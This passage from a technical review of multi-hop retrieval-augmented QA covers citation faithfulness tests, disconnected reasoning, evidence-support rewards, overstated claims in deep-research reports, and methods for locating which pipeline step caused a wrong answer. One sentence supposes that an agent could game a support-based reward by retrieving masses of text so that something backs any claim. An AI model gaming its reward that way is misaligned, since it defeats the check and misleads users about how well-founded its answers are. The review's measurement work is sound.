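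For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate is zero by design, because removing the planted words restores the original input, and the original answer didn't cite that passage. The control therefore can't explain why Command R+ scored 57% and Khan and Bhuyan's models scored much lower. Part of the reason is that Wallat and colleagues counted only cases in which the model repeated its claim, which were 63% to 70% of the total. If none of the other answers cited the altered passage, the rate over all cases would be 36% to 40%. Differences in models and prompts may explain the rest.

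Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B (2024) with three search agents that other groups trained from it with reinforcement learning in 2025. The table shows how often each model's citation followed the planted words.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
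| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (other web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The researchers summarise the untrained model's results on Wikipedia as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. That rate fits two of the three datasets, but the rate across all three is closer to one in eight. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker. After the researchers added four words of its answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon.

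Training on correct answers brought no detectable improvement, which makes sense because the rewards never depended on whether the agent cited the right passage. The only statistically reliable change was a decline for R-Search on RAGTruth. The study would probably have detected a change of seven points, but not one of two or three.

The agents couldn't run their own searches in this test, so the result may not hold for their normal use. Some of the switches may also have been reasonable, since a model told to answer from the passages can fairly cite a passage once it contains the words. Because the prompt allowed exactly one citation per sentence, the test can't cover conclusions that need two passages together.

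### Right answers without combining the facts

A model can also use the right passages without connecting them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, call this disconnected reasoning. Their example question asks, in effect, which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. If only one passage gives a date for a country's independence, a model can answer "India" without finding out when the Cold War began.

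The test for a question with two supporting facts is simple:

1. Remove the first fact and have the model answer.
2. Put it back, remove the second fact, and have the model answer again.
3. Keep whichever answer the model was more confident in.

If that answer is right, the model could have reached it without connecting the facts. With more than two facts, the researchers repeat the test for every way of dividing them into two groups. For *k* facts there are

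$$2^{k-1} - 1$$

ways, or seven for a four-hop question. One success is enough to count the question as answerable by disconnected reasoning.

XLNet, a language model from 2019, had an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. Disconnected reasoning could account for all but 17.5 points of this. The remainder was about the same for a much simpler network, so most of XLNet's apparent improvement over that network came from getting better at disconnected reasoning.

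The same experiment would be harder to interpret with a current model, because the model may have memorised that India became independent in 1947. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their test unfairly penalises models that supply a missing fact from memory and connect it correctly. A test that used invented facts would avoid this problem, since models could not have memorised them.

A proposed harder version of the benchmark presents each question once with both facts and twice with one missing, and gives the model credit only if it recognises which version has enough evidence. An XLNet model trained specifically to exploit disconnected reasoning had an F1 of 59.8 on the original questions and 40.7 on the new ones.

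Later benchmarks, including MuSiQue, included such protections from the start. *AgentHop* (2026), which uses questions about linked scientific papers, checks whether both target papers are necessary and whether the answer combines them or just puts two unrelated facts side by side. Others, such as Zhou, Liu and Dou (2025) in *How Credible Is an Answer From Retrieval-Augmented LLMs?*, changed the scoring by grading multi-hop answers separately for correctness and for support from the references.

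### Rewarding support in training

If rewarding correct answers doesn't improve citations, an obvious next step is to reward how well the sources support the answer. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* trains a small model to do this. The model reads the question, the retrieved documents and the answer, and applies six tests in order. The first three are whether the main claim cites a relevant document, whether at least two cited sources support it, and whether those sources are independent. The others cover conflicts and how firmly the answer states its conclusion. The score is the number of the first failed test, or 7 if the answer passes them all.

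The researchers first looked at 256 runs of Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had passed a check for correct answers. In 33.2% of them, the answer cited several web addresses that traced back to the same original source. Another 33.2% passed every test.

They then used a reward model built on Qwen3-4B (2025) to train Qwen3-8B to write answers from fixed sets of documents. On 512 questions, the average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19, as judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026). Much of the gain came from adding valid citations, since the number of answers that failed the first test fell from 186 to 20. Among answers that passed it, the average rose only from 3.88 to 4.32. The reward did not measure correctness, so the higher scores don't show that the answers stayed correct.

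The tests suit questions where several sources can confirm one fact, but a multi-hop answer may legitimately have only one source per hop. A strict judge would fail the Larkfield answer for lacking a second source. Careless judging might also count passages A and B as two sources for the same claim.

Other methods reward both correct answers and faithfulness to the evidence. In *GRACE* (2026), rewarding only task performance raised the F1 of Qwen3-1.7B (2025) but lowered, from 67.7 to 63.6, a score for how well its reasoning steps followed the given text. Adding a reward for each faithful step raised both scores. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a medical agent that earns credit for a correct answer only if the evidence supports it well enough. An agent that controls its own searches could still exploit this rule, for example by retrieving so much text that some of it supports almost any claim.

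### How many claims in research reports lack support

The most recent figures for deep-research reports, from October 2026, concern claims that go further than their evidence. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) extracted the main conclusions from reports on four benchmarks. For each conclusion, one model looked for supporting evidence in all the cited documents and another looked for limits and contradictions. A judge then scored how far the conclusion overstated the evidence. This method avoids the problem of checking passages one at a time.

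| System (2026) | Materially overstated | Severely overstated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 23–35% |

The ranges cover the four benchmarks, and the first column includes the severe cases. Few of these conclusions were pure inventions. For every system in the table, at most 1.8% of conclusions received the worst score, which includes claims with no support at all. A typical fault was presenting a result as universal when the sources had shown it only under certain conditions.

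The latest figures on how often citations fail to support a sentence are from August 2026. Hirsch and colleagues measured citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation that are adequately supported by one. On 20 questions, recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on gpt-oss-20b (2025). AI-Q therefore lacked adequate support for 41.3% of the sentences that needed a citation. About 31% of the errors they traced in AI-Q were inventions, which suggests that very roughly 13% of those sentences were invented. Most of the other errors were missing or incomplete citations. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the source documents, which lowers recall even if the claim is sound. Nearly all of TrajectoryKit's errors were inventions.

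*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) reported similarly low figures for models with web search. The cited page supported the claim in 39% of cases for GPT-5 Mini and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5 (both 2025), with most other commercial models in between. For GPT-5.4 (2026), the share fell from 79% to 17% when the limit on tool calls was raised from two to 150. But the check compared each claim with one page at a time and counted uncertain cases as failures. A claim that rests on two pages could therefore fail against both, and reports based on more searches probably contain more such claims.

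The choice of checker can matter as much as the choice of system. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two automatic checkers on the same 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search. One marked 28.8% of the claims as unsupported and the other marked 11.0%, but only 8.7% were marked by both.

Low rates per claim can still leave many reports with an error. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four agents write 1,440 memos from fixed sets of company documents, without any search. The documents contradicted only 1.2% to 1.8% of the claims, depending on the agent, and left another 5% to 11% unresolved. But 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. (People confirmed 94% of a sample of the contradictions. For the audit of claims marked as verified, the paper has placeholder letters where the results should be, so the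 number of missed errors is unknown.)

Codex with GPT-5.5 (2026) averaged 63 claims per memo, 1.77% of which were contradicted. If the errors were independent, about 68% of its memos would contain at least one. Only 37% did, because the errors clustered in those memos, which averaged three contradicted claims each.

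## Finding which step caused a wrong answer

If a system answers 60% of questions correctly, that score doesn't show why it got the other 40% wrong. The same wrong answer can come from a search that missed a passage, a summary that dropped a date, or a final step that misread good evidence.

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a system that checks claims against retrieved text. The claim was that Labor Day can't honour what workers have contributed to the country. The search returned the sentence that disproves it, and the model reached the right conclusion in its written reasoning but then entered the opposite verdict, "supported". A safety rule changed the verdict to "not enough information" because it found no passage in favour of the claim. Neither better retrieval nor more careful reading would have prevented this error.

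One way to look for a faulty step is to have a person or a language model read the queries, passages and summaries in a recorded trajectory and label where the run went wrong. The other is to change one step, rerun everything after it, and see whether the answer improves. Labelling takes fewer resources, but it can mistake an effect for a cause. If the Larkfield summary names the wrong engineer, the system searches for the wrong person and never retrieves passage D. A labeller who sees that the passage is missing may blame the retrieval step, although the mistake was in the summary.

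### Planting a fault and trying to find it

Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, tested how well different methods locate a fault introduced at a known hop. They changed a fact in the text retrieved at that hop, then let the agent continue. When the final answer was wrong, each method had to name the altered hop. The table shows the results for 51 failed runs with the fault at the second hop, using GPT-4o-mini (2024) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025).

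| Method | Named the right hop |
|---|---|
| Pick the earliest hop whose passages barely overlap with the correct answer | 0% |
| Have an LLM judge read the run | 49% |
| Repeat the search at one hop and keep all the others | 59% |
| Repeat the search at one hop and rerun everything after it | 14% |

The difference between 49% and 59% could be due to chance. In a separate test on three-hop questions, the faults included empty results and irrelevant documents. The LLM judge and the best repair method found only 25% to 48% of the faults at the second and third hops. Picking a hop at random would find 33%. All the methods also had the correct answer, which developers often lack.

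The 14% is surprisingly low for the method that comes closest to a proper experiment, probably because of the order of the tests. The method starts with the first hop, and rerunning everything after that hop also replaces the tampered passage at the second. If the answer improves, the method identifies the first hop as the cause. Working backwards from the last hop would in principle avoid this, because the first repair that helps would be at the faulty hop.

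A rerun also needs a control, since the answer can change even when nothing else does. The effect of correcting step *h* is

$$\Delta_h = P(\text{right} \mid h \text{ corrected, rest rerun}) - P(\text{right} \mid h \text{ unchanged, rest rerun})$$

If eight of ten reruns are right with the correction and two of ten are right without it, the effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The rate without the correction can matter even when the model's randomness is switched off. When Pavlíček and colleagues (2026) sent Qwen 3.5 9B the same 293 requests twice, it changed 20 verdicts. Most of the changes cancelled out, so the number of correct verdicts on each of the three datasets changed by only one.

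Correcting one step at a time can miss faults that occur together. If a run has two faults and either is enough to spoil the answer, correcting only one leaves the answer wrong.

### Eleven models on chemistry questions

*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, from January 2026, combines labelled runs with an experiment on the evidence. The researchers used 1,186 chemistry questions of one to four hops, drawn from research papers, Wikipedia and the chemical database PubChem. Each model answered them in three conditions:

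- **No passages:** the model answered from memory.
- **Gold passages:** it received every passage used to write the question, all at once, and nothing else.
- **Iterative retrieval:** it ran up to five searches, each returning ten passages, and wrote a partial answer before each new query.

| Model | No passages | Gold passages | Iterative retrieval | Gain over gold, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
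| GPT-4o (2024) | 32.3% | 56.3% | 82.0% | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 25.1% | 53.5% | 70.4% | 16.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard (2025) | 37.5% | 68.1% | 84.5% | 16.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 40.0% | 73.9% | 87.7% | 13.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning (2025) | 39.8% | 73.3% | 86.1% | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 41.3% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 39.0% | 72.5% | 82.3% | 9.8 |
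| GPT-5 (2025) | 45.1% | 71.7% | 80.9% | 9.2 |
| GLM 4.6 (2025) | 35.5% | 72.5% | 78.7% | 6.2 |
| Grok 4 Fast (2025) | 40.9% | 72.3% | 77.7% | 5.4 |
| Mistral Large (2024) | 32.3% | 72.6% | 75.3% | 2.7 |
| Average | 37.2% | 69.1% | 80.9% | 11.8 |

Every model did better when it searched for evidence than when it received the gold passages. This is odd because researchers usually treat gold passages as the best a retriever could do.

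### Why did searching beat the gold passages?

The researchers conclude that retrieving evidence in stages can matter more than having ideal evidence. But the models also wrote different amounts under each condition. With the gold passages, GPT-4o's answers averaged 10 tokens, which left almost no room to reason. In the search loop, it wrote about 449 tokens per question, including its partial answers.

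Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step over the same gold passages, without any searching, raised its accuracy from 56.3% to 78.1%. That increase of 21.8 points is about 85% of the largest gain in the study, which was 25.6 points, so staged retrieval could account for only about four points of that gain.

Room to reason can't fully explain the gains from iteration. Mistral Large also gave very short answers with the gold passages, yet its net gain from iteration was only 2.7 points. It solved 13.8% of all questions only by searching, but when searching, it failed on about 11% that it had solved with the gold passages. The seven reasoning models could already reason over the gold passages, yet they still gained 9.7 points on average. They wrote roughly six to eight times as much in the search loop, so extra thinking may account for some of their gain too.

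The search loop also gave the models more to read. A gold passage averaged about 188 tokens, so a four-hop question came with roughly 750 tokens. By the fifth search, the model could have up to 18 passages of 220 words each, or nearly 4,000 words. These could include definitions or alternative sources that the gold passages lacked. The extra text makes it unlikely that the loop did better by sparing the models from too much text, which is an explanation the researchers suggest. Their check found that the questions whose answers the loop corrected did not have especially long gold passages.

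### What went wrong in the searches

The researchers then had a language model label each search run, using the benchmark's list of hops. The table shows their main diagnostics. The accuracy figures cover only questions that a model had failed to answer from memory.

| Diagnostic | Meaning | How often | Accuracy with the fault | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | No retrieved passage concerns one of the hops | 16.0% of runs on average | 49.2% | 77.9% |
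| Distractor latch | The search settles on a similar but wrong group of chemicals | 15.0% to 25.8%, depending on the model | 30.9% | 84.8% |
| Stopping too early | The model runs fewer searches than there are hops and has weak evidence | 3.2% to 22.9% in eight of the models | 61.5% | 74.2% |
| Composition failure | A retrieved passage contains the right answer, but the final answer is wrong | 87.3% of wrong answers | not applicable | not applicable |

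"Weak evidence" means that the passages cover fewer than 80% of the hops or support fewer than 60% of the sentences in the partial answers. For early stopping, the last column shows runs that stopped at the right time. Runs that searched for too long were right 73.2% of the time, so extra searches mostly wasted computation. (The stopping rates for the other three models don't agree between two of the paper's tables. The main text also gives slightly lower rates for the distractor latch, 11.1% to 24.2%, perhaps because they include questions the models knew.)

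An error counts as a composition failure if the right answer appeared in a passage from any round. This definition is broad, so the 87.3% is weaker evidence than it seems that models fail to combine facts they already have. Five searches can return 50 passages, and a common chemical term may well occur in one of them without answering the question. The model also receives at most 18 of those 50 passages at the end, so the loop may have dropped the right passage in some composition failures.

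A stricter count of composition failures includes only runs that retrieved something about every hop. These runs produced 58.6% of wrong answers, so composition is still the largest category.

The paper also estimates how much accuracy each fault costs, by multiplying how often it occurs by the drop in accuracy that goes with it:

$$d = p \times \Delta$$

For Mistral Large, a distractor latch occurred in 25.8% of runs and was associated with a 47.9-point drop in accuracy. Multiplying the two gives an estimated overall loss of 12.4 points. The distractor latch had the largest estimated loss of any fault for every model (composition failure is excluded because it occurs only in wrong answers). But a hard question may lead to both a latch and a wrong answer, so preventing the latch would not necessarily recover 12.4 points.

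### Two hundred errors in FAIR-RAG

In *FAIR-RAG* (October 2025), Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli sorted 200 errors by the part of their system that caused them. A language model assigned the causes, and people checked them. The system splits a question into sub-queries, retrieves and filters documents, then checks the evidence against a list of required findings. If any are missing, it writes refined queries and searches again, for up to three rounds.

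| Cause | Share of 200 errors |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | 32.5% |
| Writing the answer | 31.0% |
| Assessing the evidence | 24.5% |
| Splitting the question | 9.0% |
| Refining queries | 1.5% |
| Filtering documents | 1.5% |

A quarter of the errors came from TriviaQA, a benchmark of mostly single-hop questions, and retrieval caused 47% of those. Without TriviaQA, retrieval's share of the errors falls to about 28%. On the three multi-hop benchmarks, evidence assessment caused 28% to 32% of the errors, so it was at least as common a cause as retrieval.

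Many of the retrieval failures also had causes outside the retriever. Most commonly, the collection, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, didn't contain the answer.

The 1.5% attributed to refining queries may understate how often the refined queries were bad. A bad query or a bad retriever can lead to a missing passage, as Wei and colleagues showed by changing the queries while keeping the retriever fixed. A labeller who sees only that the passage is missing may blame retrieval even when a bad query was the cause.

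The figure for filtering is also doubtful. In a separate test, the filter's decisions on 2WikiMultihopQA had an F1 of only 55.5%, yet the table lists filtering as the cause of just three of the 200 errors. Some of the filter's mistakes may have been harmless, for instance if another document contained the same fact. Others may have been counted as retrieval or answer-writing errors.

Aghajani Asl and colleagues conclude that the retriever and the model that writes the answer are the main bottleneck because these basic components account for 63.5% of the errors. This conclusion depends on treating evidence assessment as part of the system's design. But a language model (Llama-3-8B, from 2024) also assesses the evidence, and its mistakes include misreading family relationships in the documents. If evidence assessment errors were counted as language model errors, the language model would be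 the largest source, at 55.5%.

### One run, several labels

Suppose the Larkfield question asks where the chief engineer at the bridge's opening studied, so the right answer is Leeds. The first search returns passages A and C, but the summary keeps only Mara Voss. The second search looks for her university and returns passage B. The judging step replies "Yes", and the system answers "Delft". Neither search returns passage D. Which step should this error be counted against?

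| Rule for choosing a label | Label |
|---|---|
| Check for missing gold passages first | Missing evidence, because D never appeared |
| Check the decision to stop first | Premature stop, because the system accepted incomplete evidence |
| Choose the earliest fault | Summary error, because the summary dropped Ilves |
| Apply every label that fits | All three |

If 100 errors were all like this one, missing evidence would count as the cause of all of them under the first rule and none of them under the second. Rerunning the search with one correction at a time could show which step caused the error. Adding passage D without changing the summary would leave nothing in the memory to connect Tom Ilves with the bridge, whereas with a corrected summary the system could search for Ilves and find passage D itself.

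Wei and colleagues give each wrong answer one label and check for causes in a fixed order: grading error, giving up, reasoning error, then missing evidence. Stopping before a needed passage is found therefore counts as a reasoning error, but only in their system with a register, because the register records the decision to stop.

In the chemistry study, composition failures account for 87.3% of wrong answers if they take priority over coverage gaps, and 58.6% if coverage gaps take priority. The difference of about 29 points consists of runs with both faults.

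### Why studies disagree about the main cause

Even with clear rules, error counts from different studies are hard to compare. The table shows the share of wrong answers where the system lacked necessary evidence and the share where it had that evidence. Some rows don't add up to 100% because some studies have other categories, such as giving up.

| Study | Model | Evidence missing | Wrong despite the evidence |
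|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, without register | GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 69% | 9% |
| Wei and colleagues, with register | GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 44% | 26%, including some early stops |
| Aghajani Asl and colleagues | Mainly Llama 3 (2024) | 32.5% | 31.0%, plus 24.5% in evidence assessment |
| Diehl and Lim | Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini (2025) | 45% | 55% |
| *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* | Eleven models (2024–2025) | At most 41% | 59% |
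| Pavlíček and colleagues, small collections | Qwen 3.5 9B (2026) | 3% | 90% |
| Pavlíček and colleagues, full collections | Qwen 3.5 9B (2026) | 76% | 22% |

The last two rows are the most instructive because they use the same 293 claims and the same model. The system searched tiny collections built from the annotated evidence in one condition, and about 20.8 million Wikipedia passages or large archives of web pages in the other. With the larger collections, the main problem changed from using evidence to finding it. Part of this shift comes from the web claims, for which the researchers had to count whole pages instead of annotated answers. Still, a developer who tested only the small collections would have concluded that retrieval was nearly solved.

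Which step causes most wrong answers can depend as much on the benchmark as on the collection. *SupportChain* (2026) tests small models. In a single run on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, most wrong answers came when the model had every gold passage. MuSiQue was harder, and on 52.4% of its four-hop questions, none of the system's several attempts was right.

Mo and colleagues count failed hops rather than wrong answers, so a single four-hop question can add four failures to their total. Their percentages therefore can't be compared with those in the table.

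### How far can we trust the labels?

Most of these studies use an LLM judge to decide which answers are wrong, and some use another to explain why. In the FAIR-RAG study, Llama-3-8B graded the answers and agreed with a human expert on 90% of 300 cases. That sounds good enough for comparing systems, but it can badly distort a sample of errors. If a system is right with probability *a*, and the judge is wrong with probability *e* whether or not the answer is right, then the share of "wrong" answers that are in fact right is

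$$\frac{a e}{a e + (1 - a)(1 - e)}$$

If grading has a 10% error rate, about 7% of the answers marked wrong are actually correct for a system that is right 40% of the time. For a system that is right 85% of the time, the share is 39%. Because this share grows as systems improve, a person should check a strong system's supposed errors before anyone analyses them.

Agreement on one sample may also not hold for every system. In the same study, the judge accepted 37.6% of ReAct's answers on MuSiQue, although only 1.8% contained the reference answer. Some may have been correct but worded differently, but it seems unlikely that so many were, because most MuSiQue answers are short names, dates or places.

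Judges can be too strict as well. The reference answer to one chemistry question about a field of study was "uranium chemistry", and the model gave the broader term "actinide chemistry". The researchers use this as an example of a failure to combine evidence, but it could just as well be a failure to answer specifically enough.

Gold passages are an imperfect guide to what a system needed. Wei and colleagues could match only 87.9% of MuSiQue's gold paragraphs to passages in their collection. If the unmatched paragraphs were spread at random, 77% of two-hop questions would have all their gold paragraphs matched, but only 60% of four-hop questions would. Depending on how the check treats unmatched paragraphs, it could miss a real gap or report a false one.

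Memory can hide a fault, because a model that already knows the answer can get it right even if retrieval fails. HotpotQA and similar benchmarks have been public for years and are probably in training data, which is why the chemistry researchers chose a newer benchmark. Their models still answered 25% to 45% of the questions with no passages. Excluding those questions, as they did for the diagnostics, helps but doesn't remove the problem. A model that can't give the final answer from memory may still know one of the hops, which may be why answers were right 49.2% of the time despite a coverage gap. Excluding questions also leaves each model with a different set, which makes comparisons between models less exact.

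Retrieval can also make a model replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Once they could search, the models in the chemistry study gave wrong answers to an average of 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory. The rate ranged from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large.

Most of the error counts come from small or older models, and the mix of faults varies between models, so a developer using a current model can't assume that the same faults will dominate. In the chemistry study, GPT-5 had the highest rate of coverage gaps (29.0%) and the lowest share of composition failures (71.8% of its wrong answers). It often stopped after a single search, and on 31.8% of the multi-hop questions it already knew, it did so without finding evidence for every hop.

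### A practical order of tests

A developer with a failing system can use the experiments in these studies to narrow down the cause. It makes sense to start with easy tests for problems that could make later results misleading.

1. **Run the system again without changing anything.** If many answers change, small improvements in later tests may just be noise.
2. **Have a person check a sample of the wrong answers.** Set aside grading mistakes and questions with more than one good answer.
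3. **Remove retrieval.** Set aside questions the model can answer from memory, since they reveal little about the search.
4. **Supply the gold passages and let the model reason.** If it still fails, check whether the passages really contain the answer. If they do, the problem is in reading or combining them. GPT-4o's results show why the instruction to reason matters: without it, this test would have made the model look much worse at using evidence than it was.
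5. **Follow the evidence through the failed runs.** For each necessary fact, check whether it is in the collection, the search results, the summary and the final prompt. The first place where it disappears is the first place to test, though an earlier mistake may have caused the loss.
6. **If the search missed the fact, change one part at a time.** Try better queries with the same retriever, then keep more results, and only then replace the retriever. If the fact isn't in the collection, add a source or have the system abstain.
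7. **If the summary lost the fact, bypass the summary.** Give the final step the original passages and a fresh start, without the system's earlier conclusions. Check the answer against those passages too, because a check against the summary would repeat its mistakes.
8. **If the system stopped too early, make it continue.** Compare this with extra searches on a random set of runs, to see whether the stopping decision was really the problem.
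9. **Compare the answer before and after any automatic checks.** In the fact-checking study, such rules changed 24 verdicts on the small collections. Ten of these had been right, and only five changes corrected a mistake.

If one important run remains unexplained, you can correct its last step and rerun from there several times, then do the same for the step before it, and so on. Each set of reruns needs a matching set without the correction for comparison. If no single correction helps, the run may have two faults, and the next test is to correct two steps together.
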